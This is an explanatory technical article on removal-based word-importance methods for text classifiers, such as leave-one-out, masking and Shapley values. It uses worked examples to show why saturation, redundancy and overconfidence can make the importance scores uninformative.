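# Removal-based explanations for text classifiers: why deleting or masking single words can give uninformative importance scores

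## How deleting or masking a word produces an importance score

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or genuine for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and people can't tell why one made a particular decision by reading its millions of internal numbers. Removal-based explanation is a family of techniques for finding the reason without examining those numbers. An analyst removes a word from the text, runs the classifier again and notes how much the output changes. That change is the word's importance score, or attribution, and software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights over the text. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which such highlights helped people detect fake film reviews and find biases in classifiers.

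The technique can give uninformative scores even when the classifier performs well. Removing any single word may barely change the output, so the scores come out nearly equal, often all close to zero. Such scores are consistent with several explanations. The classifier may not use the words, several words may provide the same evidence (redundancy), or the classifier may be so confident that losing real evidence barely changes its probability (saturation). Most of the foundational experiments on neural text classifiers date from 2016 to 2023. They use LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time, or BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and then trained further (fine-tuned) as classifiers.

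### Leave-one-out on a five-word review

Take the review "Thin plot but superb acting" and a classifier f that returns the probability that a review is positive. (The numbers here are invented, to show the arithmetic.) On the full text f returns 0.90. Remove "Thin", run the classifier on "plot but superb acting", and it returns 0.96. Put "Thin" back, remove "plot", run it again, and so on to the end. The score of each word is the first probability minus the second:

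score of token i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here x is the whole text, and a token is a word or piece of a word that the classifier receives as one unit. Scoring a token's importance by deleting or masking it is called leave-one-out (LOO).

| Word removed | Text the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" | LOO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | plot but superb acting | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| plot | Thin but superb acting | 0.89 | 0.01 |
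| but | Thin plot superb acting | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| superb | Thin plot but acting | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| acting | Thin plot but superb | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Here LOO works as intended. "Superb" supports the prediction, "Thin" counts against it and so has a negative score, and the two nouns have little effect. This took six runs, one for the full text and one for each word.

Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, credits the formula to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), who compared a classifier's predictions with and without a feature of the input. Computer vision researchers call this operation occlusion. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to neural models of language. They erased words, single dimensions of word vectors, and hidden units, and they also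 trained a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision.

### The three choices behind every method

LOO belongs to a large family of explanation methods. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, share the same structure. Each method is defined by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to condense the measurements into one result per feature. LOO as computed above deletes the word, measures the probability of one class and takes a single difference. These choices can be combined freely, so an analyst who distrusts deletion can remove words another way and keep the rest of the method.

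Covert and colleagues also count a feature as removed only if the output no longer depends on what that feature was. "Thin plot but … acting" must get the same probability whether the missing word was "superb" or "dreadful". Otherwise some trace of the word remains, and the difference in output understates the word's contribution.

### What stands in for the missing word

Text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths, so the simplest replacement rule is to leave the word out. The model then receives four tokens instead of five. "Acting" moves up one position, next to "but", so deletion also affects words the analyst did not mean to change.

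Other rules keep the gap open:

- **Zero vector.** A neural classifier first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The analyst overwrites one vector with zeros. The text keeps its length, but the model receives a vector that normally belongs to no word.
- **Padding token (PAD).** Software appends this filler to short texts so that a batch has equal lengths, and the classifier ordinarily skips it. Here it turns up in the middle of a sentence. The label "zero" can hide this rule: Pham and colleagues implemented their "zero" baseline for BERT with the padding token.
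- **Unknown-word token (UNK).** This symbol stands for anything outside the model's vocabulary. The model receives the information that some word stood here, without its identity.
- **Mask token (MASK).** BERT's developers hid about 15 per cent of the words in its original training texts and trained it to predict them, so the symbol itself is familiar to the model. Fine-tuning for sentiment normally uses whole texts, however, and the classifier may never have had to judge a review with a mask in it.
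- **Blocked attention position.** In BERT and RoBERTa each position in the text draws on the others through weights known as attention. The analyst sets the weights on one position to zero. Word order and length survive and no foreign symbol enters the text.

The last option is to put another word in the gap. A single substitute makes the score depend on an accident, since "fine" and "awful" would give opposite impressions of what "superb" was worth, so methods of this type average over many. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the common rules as one formula:

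f(remaining words) = average of f(remaining words, z), with z drawn from a distribution q

With a fixed stand-in such as a mask token, q puts all its weight on one value. If q is the marginal distribution, z is drawn according to how often each word occurs overall, regardless of the sentence around it. If q is the conditional distribution, z is drawn according to how likely each word is given the remaining words. Input marginalization approximates the conditional version by using a masked language model to propose words. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It is also the hardest to compute, and Lin and colleagues warn that estimating it is error-prone.

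The argument for using plausible substitutes is that other alterations can produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. For example, deleting "superb" can leave "Thin plot but acting", which hardly anyone would write. Harbecke points out that a model that has learned some syntax might treat the ungrammaticality itself as an indicator, so the score would mix the effect of losing "superb" with the reaction to a broken sentence. Lin and colleagues make the concern more precise, noting that two classifiers that agree on every realistic text can still receive different scores under a fixed stand-in, because those scores depend on behaviour on unrealistic texts, where the classifiers may disagree. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) therefore argues for altered inputs that stay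 within the training distribution. Pham and colleagues, however, describe the harm to text explanations as a hypothesis that researchers based on evidence from computer vision.

### Which output to measure

The LOO score in the table is a difference of probabilities. Many methods measure a difference of log-odds instead:

log-odds(p) = log₂(p / (1 − p))

score of token i = log-odds(f(x)) − log-odds(f(x without i))

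Log-odds stretch the probability scale near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 and a fall from 0.600 to 0.591 are both 0.009 in probability, but in base-2 log-odds the first is 3.3 and the second is 0.05. When a classifier is very confident, log-odds therefore reveal small changes that rounding probabilities to two decimals would hide.

Computing LOO scores in log-odds instead of probability does not change their order within a single text. The term for the full text is the same for every word, and log-odds always rise with probability, so the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability comes first on both scales. In the example, "superb" goes from 0.75 to 5.67, "but" from 0.09 to 1.08 and "Thin" from −0.06 to −1.42. The order by absolute size can change, however. Ignoring sign, "but" has a larger score than "Thin" in probability and a smaller one in log-odds. A highlighter that colours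 words by strength of influence in either direction would therefore produce two different pictures from the same six runs.

Li and colleagues used yet another measure, the relative change in the negative log-likelihood of the correct label. If P is the probability of that label on the full text and P′ the probability after erasure, the scores in their tables correspond to

score = (log P′ / log P) − 1

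The formula divides by log P, which is close to zero when the model is confident, so confident predictions produce inflated scores. A fall in P from 0.99 to 0.50 scores about 68, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 scores about 1.4. The formula as printed in the paper gives these scores the opposite sign.

Li and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. Averaged over the test sentences that contain it, "masterpiece" scored 3.3 in the plain network, 32 in the LSTM and 104 in the bidirectional LSTM. Li and colleagues attribute the LSTMs' greater sensitivity to the gates that control the flow of information inside them, but some of the gap could also come from the LSTMs being more confident. The negative scores are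 easier to interpret and were useful for finding errors. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label, "revelatory" scored −0.90 because the bidirectional LSTM came much closer to the correct label without it.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues found that importance spread more evenly over the dimensions of the word vectors when they trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With one set of pretrained vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, another dimension became dominant. After they removed both, importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions, and performance did not drop. The first dimension's high score therefore described one trained network and did not show that the task needed that dimension.

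On any scale, the score also depends on which class's output is measured. Li and colleagues used the output for the correct label, while other methods use the output for the label the classifier chose. With two classes, this choice matters only when the classifier is wrong, in which case it reverses the sign of every score.

### How to combine the runs

LOO compares the full text with the text minus one word. A method could also start from an empty text and add one word, or remove words in groups. The Shapley value, which SHAP takes from cooperative game theory, combines all of these comparisons. For each word, it measures how much adding the word to every subset of the other words changes the output, then takes a weighted average of the changes.

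A Shapley value is a weighted average, and the LOO difference is the term in which the subset contains all the other words. For a text of n tokens, that term has a weight of 1/n. Examples in the treebank data that Pham and colleagues used have about 20 tokens, so the LOO difference has a twentieth of the weight and the other 524,287 subsets share the rest. An exact calculation would need over a million runs, compared with 21 for LOO, so practical versions use samples.

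If each word added a fixed amount to the output regardless of the other words, all these summaries would give identical scores and the extra runs would be unnecessary. The scores differ when words interact. In their survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) call LOO the most straightforward strategy of its type, but criticize it for treating input features as independent and ignoring correlations among them. LOO gives a score of zero to a word that matters only when some other word is missing.

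### How researchers test the scores

Nobody has a list of true importance scores for a neural network, so researchers test explanations indirectly.

A **deletion curve** plots the classifier's probability as the tester removes words, starting with the highest-ranked. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, treats a small area under this curve as the sign of a good explanation, because it means the probability dropped sharply. Pham and colleagues delete one token at a time until a fifth of the text is gone.

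**Comprehensiveness** and **sufficiency** compress the same idea into two numbers. Both come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each label. If R is the set of top-ranked tokens, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing R sharply lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only R largely preserves that confidence.

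All of these tests remove words, so they too need a replacement rule and may produce out-of-distribution inputs. They are also partly circular. Harbecke calls the division between explanation methods and evaluation methods a false dichotomy, since occlusion serves as both. For example, LOO by definition ranks first the word whose removal causes the largest drop, so if a test removes words in the same way, no other method can beat LOO on the first step of the deletion curve.

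*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced **ROAR** (remove and retrain), which avoids testing a classifier on inputs unlike its training data. The tester removes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. The tester repeats the training for a total of five runs per setting to allow for chance variation. A larger fall means a better ranking. The paper acknowledges that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

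**Agreement with human highlights** measures the overlap between the top-ranked words and the words that annotators marked as evidence for the label. It doesn't require removing words, but it assumes that the classifier uses the same evidence a person would. Harbecke objects that explanations are especially useful when this assumption fails, for instance when a model relies on an accidental pattern in the dataset, and a correct explanation would then score badly.

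Weight randomization, a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. Scores that stay the same cannot depend on what the classifier learned. Passing the test doesn't show that the scores are correct, since they can change with the weights and still be wrong.

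### When a set of scores is uninformative

If the classifier returns 0.99 for the full text and for every version with one word missing, every LOO score is 0.00, and any ranking depends on how the software breaks ties, often by position in the text. Reporting more decimals or switching to log-odds will separate scores that are equal only because of rounding. But equal scores can be correct, as in "The film opens on Friday", where no word should matter for sentiment.

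Differences between word scores can also be smaller than the noise. This noise comes from choices that shouldn't matter, such as the replacement rule or the random starting point of fine-tuning. It is easy to miss because LOO on a fixed network involves no sampling, so a second run normally gives the same scores. Suppose the words in a review score between 0.002 and 0.006, and switching from deletion to the mask token shifts individual scores by 0.01. The ranking of the words then depends at least as much on the replacement rule as on the classifier.

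Scores that differ widely between words can also be uninformative if they rank the words no better than chance. One can test this by removing words in random order many times and comparing the resulting deletion curves with the curve for the ranking being tested. If that curve falls in the middle of the random ones, the ranking does not identify the words that the prediction depends on.

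## Why a robust classifier gives near-uniform scores: a worked example

A classifier is robust to word loss if its output hardly moves when a text loses one token. Small LOO scores then follow by definition. Let ε be the largest change in output that deleting any one token can cause. An LOO score is exactly such a change, so for every token i

−ε ≤ score of token i ≤ ε

This holds for tokens the classifier relies on heavily as well as for tokens it ignores.

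The bound also limits the sum of the scores, which is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for a text of 20 tokens with ε = 0.01. If removing all the tokens lowers the probability by 0.5, the scores don't account for at least 0.3 of that drop. This remainder appears only when several tokens are removed together, and LOO removes them one at a time.

Scores limited to a small range can still rank words correctly. For example, scores of 0.009, 0.004 and 0.001 are all within the limit ε = 0.01 and can give the right order for three words. But no two scores can differ by more than 2ε, so when ε is small, noise from the replacement rule or the fine-tuning run can easily exceed the differences between them.

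Even a highly confident classifier can have a large ε, and the value depends on the replacement rule. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) scored the words of "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled negative. Deleting words gave a largest score of 1, meaning that the loss of one word moved the classifier from near-certainty in the right label to near-certainty in the wrong one. Replacing words with the unknown-word token gave a largest score of 0.35. Harbecke and Alt suspect that classifiers of longer texts are much less sensitive to single words, but they tested only sentences and sentence pairs.

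### Three classifiers, one prediction

Take the review "Superb cast, gorgeous photography, brilliant script" and three invented classifiers. Each computes a number known as a logit and converts it into the probability of "positive":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

The logit is the log-odds computed with the natural logarithm instead of base 2, so a logit of 2 equals about 2.9 on the base-2 scale. The nouns don't affect the output of any of the classifiers.

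- **Classifier A** adds 2 to the logit for each of the three adjectives.
- **Classifier B** has a logit of 6 if at least one of the adjectives is present, and 0 otherwise.
- **Classifier C** has a logit of 6 whatever the text.

On the full review all three have a logit of 6 and return 0.9975. They come apart only as adjectives disappear.

| Adjectives left in the review | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
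| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| 2 | 0.9820 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| 1 | 0.8808 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.9975 |

LOO uses only the top two rows of this table.

### Classifier A: saturation

Deleting "superb" lowers classifier A's logit from 6 to 4. The probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9820, so the LOO score is 0.0155. "Gorgeous" and "brilliant" get the same score, and the three scores add up to 0.047. Deleting all three adjectives together lowers the probability by 0.4975, so the LOO scores account for less than 10 per cent of the fall.

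This happens because the function that turns logits into probabilities is nearly flat at a logit of 6 and steep around 0. Reducing the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability by 0.0155, from 4 to 2 by 0.1012, and from 2 to 0 by 0.3808. LOO measures each deletion from the full text, where the curve is flattest. Extra evidence makes the problem worse. With five such adjectives the logit would be 10, and deleting one would lower the probability by only 0.0003, although each word would still add 2 to the logit.

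Measuring the scores in log-odds fixes the problem for classifier A. Each adjective then scores 2, and the three scores add up to the full logit of 6. The switch changes the size of the scores but not their order. If the adjectives instead added 3, 2 and 1 to the logit, their probability scores would be 0.045, 0.016 and 0.004, which are already in the right order.

### Classifiers B and C: redundancy, or no evidence at all

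In classifier B, deleting "superb" leaves two other adjectives, either of which is enough to keep the logit at 6. The output does not change, so the score is zero in probability, in log-odds and on any other scale. Classifier C ignores the text, so its LOO scores are also zero, identical to those of B, which depends entirely on the three adjectives.

Explanation researchers have long known of this failure. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) criticized the LOO method, whose formula comes from a 2008 paper that Kononenko co-wrote. They use the example of "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so both values look irrelevant and nothing is left to account for the result. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives a similar example from finance, in which leave-one-out assigns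 zero to both of the features that produce a return.

The literature often calls classifier B's behavior "saturation". Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. With both inputs at 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged. They call this saturation, but it is redundancy in the sense used here, and switching to log-odds would not help. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "saturation" for a problem with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. In its example, the gradient is 0.034, but removing the feature would change the output by 0.993. LOO handles that case correctly because it removes the whole feature.

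Redundancy is usually less complete than in classifier B. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, describes a test with two equally noisy copies of one signal. LOO assigned the pair about half of its joint value, plausibly because two noisy copies together are more accurate than one, so removing either still reduces accuracy somewhat. Repeated praise in a review may similarly produce scores that are too low but not zero.

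A classifier's reaction to broken grammar can also produce a score of zero. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting a negative word from a negative review would then remove some evidence for the label, but the broken grammar would add some. If the two effects are equal, the word scores zero even though no other word duplicates it.

Deleting the group of adjectives distinguishes B from C, because the probability falls by 0.4975 in B and does not change in C. Deleting only two adjectives is not enough, so an analyst who doesn't know which words belong together has to search for the group. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If exactly three words support the prediction, as in B, only one of those triples lowers the probability when deleted. LIME and subset search are ways to organize this search.

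Running the classifier once on an empty text distinguishes B from C. Adding each word alone to the empty text identifies the adjectives in B, since each raises the probability by 0.4975. The three gains sum to 1.49, three times the real difference, so this procedure overcounts redundant words, whereas LOO undercounts them. It also tests the classifier on one-word reviews, which may be very unlike its training data.

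### Shapley values for the three classifiers

The Shapley value avoids the zeros of classifier B because it also measures each adjective when the others are absent. For a text of n words, the value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. Here |S| is the number of words in the set, and f(S) is the output for a text that keeps only those words.

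If we add the words to an empty text one at a time in random order, the weight of S is the probability that we add exactly the words in S before word i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding word i, over all n! orders.

In classifier B the nouns change nothing, so only the six possible orders of the adjectives matter. Whichever adjective arrives first raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9975, and the other two add nothing. "Superb" arrives first in two of the six orders, so its value is

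(2 × 0.4975 + 4 × 0) / 6 = 0.166

The other adjectives get the same value, and together the three account for the full 0.4975. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this the efficiency axiom, which requires the values to add up to the difference between the model's output when all the features are known and its output when none are. Under their other axioms, features with the same effect get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for the sum of two games equal the sums of the values for each game. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, applied the uniqueness result from game theory to a class of explanation methods.

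For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko get 1/8 for each value. They treat a hidden value as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected result with both hidden is 3/4, and the two values share the remaining 1/4. The total credit therefore depends on the rule for replacing hidden values.

For classifier A, each adjective is added first, second or third equally often, with gains of 0.3808, 0.1012 and 0.0155 respectively. Its average gain is again 0.166.

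| Measurement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO score of each adjective, probability | 0.0155 | 0 | 0 |
| LOO score of each adjective, natural log-odds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in probability when all three go | 0.4975 | 0.4975 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each adjective, probability | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0 |

Shapley values thus distinguish B from C but not A from B. An analyst also needs the LOO log-odds to see whether the adjectives add up or duplicate one another.

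Redundancy also lowers each word's Shapley value. Ten interchangeable adjectives would get 0.05 each, and sampling error makes such small values hard to interpret. In classifier B, each sampled order gives an adjective either 0.4975 or 0, so even with only three adjectives, an estimate from 100 orders is typically off by about 0.02.

Shapley values have other problems that more samples cannot fix. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue that SHAP scores can mislead users for arbitrarily many Boolean classifiers (functions of true-or-false inputs). They report the same problem even in regression models with a guaranteed limit on how fast the output changes.

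### When the bound holds for every partial text

Classifier B is robust only near the full review. When only one adjective is left, deleting it lowers the output by 0.4975, and the Shapley values are large because they include that step. If a classifier also satisfied the bound for every partial text, with ε = 0.01, deleting all 20 tokens could lower its output by at most 0.2. No Shapley value could exceed 0.01, because each is an average of changes no larger than 0.01.

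*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows how to build a classifier with a provable bound of this kind. The method draws random masks that keep each token with probability λ, runs an ordinary classifier on each masked version of the text and averages the outputs. Removing one token does not change the runs in which the mask had already hidden it, which are a share 1 − λ of the total. In the other runs, the probability can change by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most λ, so ε = λ for any text and any underlying classifier.

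Xue and colleagues want this insensitivity because they count an explanation as stable if adding more tokens to the selected ones doesn't change the label. With two classes, λ = 1/8 and a smoothed probability of 0.9975, their theorem implies that removing any three tokens cannot change the label, but the insensitivity that guarantees this also limits every LOO score.

The provable limit is loose, however. At λ = 1/8 it allows a score of 0.125 per token, or 2.5 over 20 tokens, although a probability can fall by at most 1. A guarantee of 0.01 per token would require λ = 0.01. With independent masks, about 82 per cent of the runs on a 20-token text would then receive no tokens, and the classifier would be close to classifier C. Accuracy suffers well before that point. When Xue and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentiment in tweets and two image classifiers, accuracy fell as λ shrank, though less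 sharply for RoBERTa than for the older image network, ResNet50.

Moderate smoothing can have the opposite effect on redundant words and make their scores larger. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, analyse smoothing by splitting the output into weights for groups of words, where a group's weight counts only if all its words are present. For classifier B, each adjective alone has a weight of 0.4975, each pair −0.4975 and the triple 0.4975. The LOO score of "superb" adds the weights of every group that contains it, one single word, two pairs and the triple:

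0.4975 × (1 − 2 + 1) = 0

Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing multiplies the weight of a group of k words by λᵏ. At λ = 1/2 the sum becomes

0.4975 × (1/2 − 2/4 + 1/8) = 0.062

The terms no longer cancel, because smoothing shrinks the terms for large groups of words more than those for single words. Some of the random masks hide both "gorgeous" and "brilliant", and in those runs the loss of "superb" matters. A classifier with a stronger guarantee can therefore have more informative LOO scores than the original. However, the scores now describe the smoothed classifier, whose probability for the full review has dropped to 0.935.

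Jin and colleagues also measured how often a prediction stays the same when they keep the quarter of the features that a method ranks highest and add random others. For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP did best, and every method beat a random selection. For RoBERTa on tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart. This could happen if the label rarely depends on which quarter of the tokens remains, although the experiment does not isolate that cause.

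### Stable scores and small scores

Robustness can also mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Lin and colleagues studied this property in 2023. They assume that the classifier is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant L limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

For LOO and Shapley values with a fixed stand-in, they prove that the scores φ of two inputs with d features satisfy

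distance(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ 2√d × L × distance(x, x′)

The theorem compares scores between two inputs and doesn't limit how large the scores for a single input can be. For example, with zero as the stand-in, the model f(x) = 0.05 × x₁ gives its feature a LOO score of 0.5 at x₁ = 10. Moving x₁ by 0.1 changes that score by only 0.005, so the score is both large and stable. Classifier C's scores are also perfectly stable, but they are all zero.

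If x′ is the same text with token i replaced, the Lipschitz assumption limits the size of the token's score to L times the distance between the token's vector and its replacement's vector. This product is a value of ε for the token. The bound holds for replacements that keep the text's length, such as the zero vector or the mask token. It does not directly cover deletion, which shifts the later words. The distance between the two vectors can also be large, so a moderate L may still permit a large score.

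Lin and colleagues compare summary methods by how much they amplify errors in the outputs for all subsets of features. With d features, the largest amplification is √(d + 1) for LOO and √(2/d) for the Shapley value, or 4.6 and 0.32 for 20 tokens. LOO's worst case shifts every score by the same amount, though, so the ranking doesn't change.

Smaller scores can make explanations look more stable than they are. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues multiplied the coefficients of a logistic regression by factors from 0.05 to 2, and the largest differences between explanations grew in proportion to the factor. Smaller coefficients bring the model's probabilities closer together, which shrinks the scores. Dividing every score by ten would also divide the distance between two explanations by ten, without making the ranking any more reliable.

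Their experiments with neural networks are more convincing on this point. They trained networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that encourages a smaller L, and then changed the inputs slightly. The explanations changed less as the penalty grew. Rank correlations, which do not depend on the size of the scores, showed the same trend, so smaller scores alone cannot explain it. Heavy weight decay reduced accuracy on one of the image datasets. The networks classified wines from chemical measurements and images from pixels, so the experiments did not test the effect on word rankings.

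## Overconfident classifiers and a nearest-neighbour measure of support

A classifier's output may barely change when any one word is removed because the remaining text still supports the label. But many neural networks stay just as confident when the text no longer supports any label, and LOO scores look much the same in both cases. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this overconfidence in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by removing words one after another until almost nothing was left.

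### Input reduction

People who use LOO normally look at the highest-scoring words. Feng and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring ones, in a procedure they call input reduction:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its prediction.
2. Compute the LOO score of each remaining word for that prediction.
3. Remove the word with the lowest score.
4. If the prediction stays the same, return to step 2. If it changes, put the last word back and stop.

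Removing each word in turn takes one model run per word at every step, so they approximated each score by the dot product of the word's vector and the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. They report that this selects the same words as real removal. To find even shorter texts, they added a beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions and chooses among the five least important words instead of always removing the least important one.

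Feng and colleagues tested models on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it predicts whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In VQA, it answers a question about an image. All three models processed language with LSTMs. Feng and colleagues shortened the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact.

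On average, 2.27 words of the question remained on SQuAD, 1.50 words of the hypothesis on SNLI and 2.30 words of the question on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one case, when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues report similar results for tasks with a single text, including sentiment analysis.

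They then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. The last column of the table gives the results of a later test, run after they had fine-tuned the models to be less confident on reduced texts.

| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Reduced text | Reduced text after fine-tuning |
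|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The workers did far worse on most of the reduced texts, which had been shortened in a way that kept the models' answers the same. When workers chose between a reduced text and random words from the same original, they preferred the reduced text only 42 to 62 per cent of the time. However, their accuracy on contradictions stayed well above the 33 per cent that guessing would give, perhaps because a single word like "sleeping" is enough to contradict a premise about people running.

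Input reduction searches for shortened texts that keep the label, so it shows that such texts exist but not how common they are. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) instead deletes the half of the tokens with the lowest gradient scores. RoBERTa's predicted label stayed the same for 82.5 per cent of film-review sentences and for 69.4 per cent of the pairs in MNLI, a dataset with the same three labels as SNLI. Crowd workers judged about 86 per cent of the texts shortened this way to be meaningless. Across all the paper's ways of damaging reviews, such as shuffling or deleting words, RoBERTa's confidence averaged 99.1 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent on intact reviews.

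So the problem persists in transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. But Gupta and colleagues go too far in expecting a reliable model to choose a label at random on such inputs, because their deletions spared the most important words, and a review cut down to "tedious mess" is still recognisably negative.

### Why the confidence stays high

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks are often much more confident than accurate. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in those answers. In the paper's experiments, deeper networks, wider networks and networks trained with less weight decay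 were less well calibrated.

Feng and colleagues attribute their results mainly to this overconfidence, which extends to inputs far from the training data. In one of their examples, a paragraph says where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removes "Broncos" first. The question no longer identifies a team, but the model's confidence in the start of the answer rises from 0.90 to 0.92. It is 0.93 when only "Where did practice Super ?" is left.

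LOO would give "Broncos" a score near zero here, and Feng and colleagues point out that this is correct because the model does neglect the word. LOO is less helpful when the neglect appears only after several other words have been removed. Its scores can also change abruptly as words are removed. In another SQuAD question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only the lowest-scoring word had been removed in between.

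Late overfitting does not fully explain the results. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after every training epoch, and the early versions behaved similarly. Patterns in the datasets are another possible cause. SNLI hypotheses contain words that predict the label without the premise, so a model may have learned from real data to be confident about a single word. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced hypotheses to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time. That agreement could come from a flaw common to both networks or from a shortcut that both learned from the same data.

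Their remedy was to fine-tune each model on whole and reduced texts together, maximizing

Σ log f(correct label | whole text) + λ Σ H(f(· | reduced text))

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and λ sets the weight of the second sum. The fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on whole texts (from 77.4 to 78.0 on SQuAD, by less than 0.1 on the other tasks). The average length of the reduced texts grew to 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. Reduction of the Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths did not make the reduced texts longer.

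The longer reduced inputs are weak evidence that the training fixed the problem, because the models were trained on the output of the same procedure used to test them. The human results are more independent, and they improved in every row of the table except neutral SNLI pairs. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether LOO scores on whole texts became more informative. The same question applies to the related approach of training on masked inputs.

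### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction often works best for calibration. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, which the analyst fits on held-out labelled data. With two classes,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit / T))

An overconfident classifier needs a temperature T above 1, which enlarges scores that saturation had compressed. For classifier A in the worked example, removing "superb" would lower the probability by 0.072 at T = 2 instead of 0.0155. But in a two-class task, neither temperature scaling nor the switch to log-odds can change the order of the words or raise the zero scores of redundant words. On the log-odds scale, temperature scaling only divides every score by T.

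Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. It preserves the order of the classes for each text, but LOO compares the probability of one class across several texts, and with three or more classes temperature scaling can change the order of the resulting word scores. Suppose removing "dog" from a text gives logits of 2, 0 and 0, and removing "sleeping" gives 2, 1 and −10. At T = 1, the first class has a probability of 0.79 without "dog" and 0.73 without "sleeping", so "sleeping" has the higher score. At T = 2, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.62, so "dog" has the higher score. Temperature scaling gives no reason to trust the new order more than the old one.

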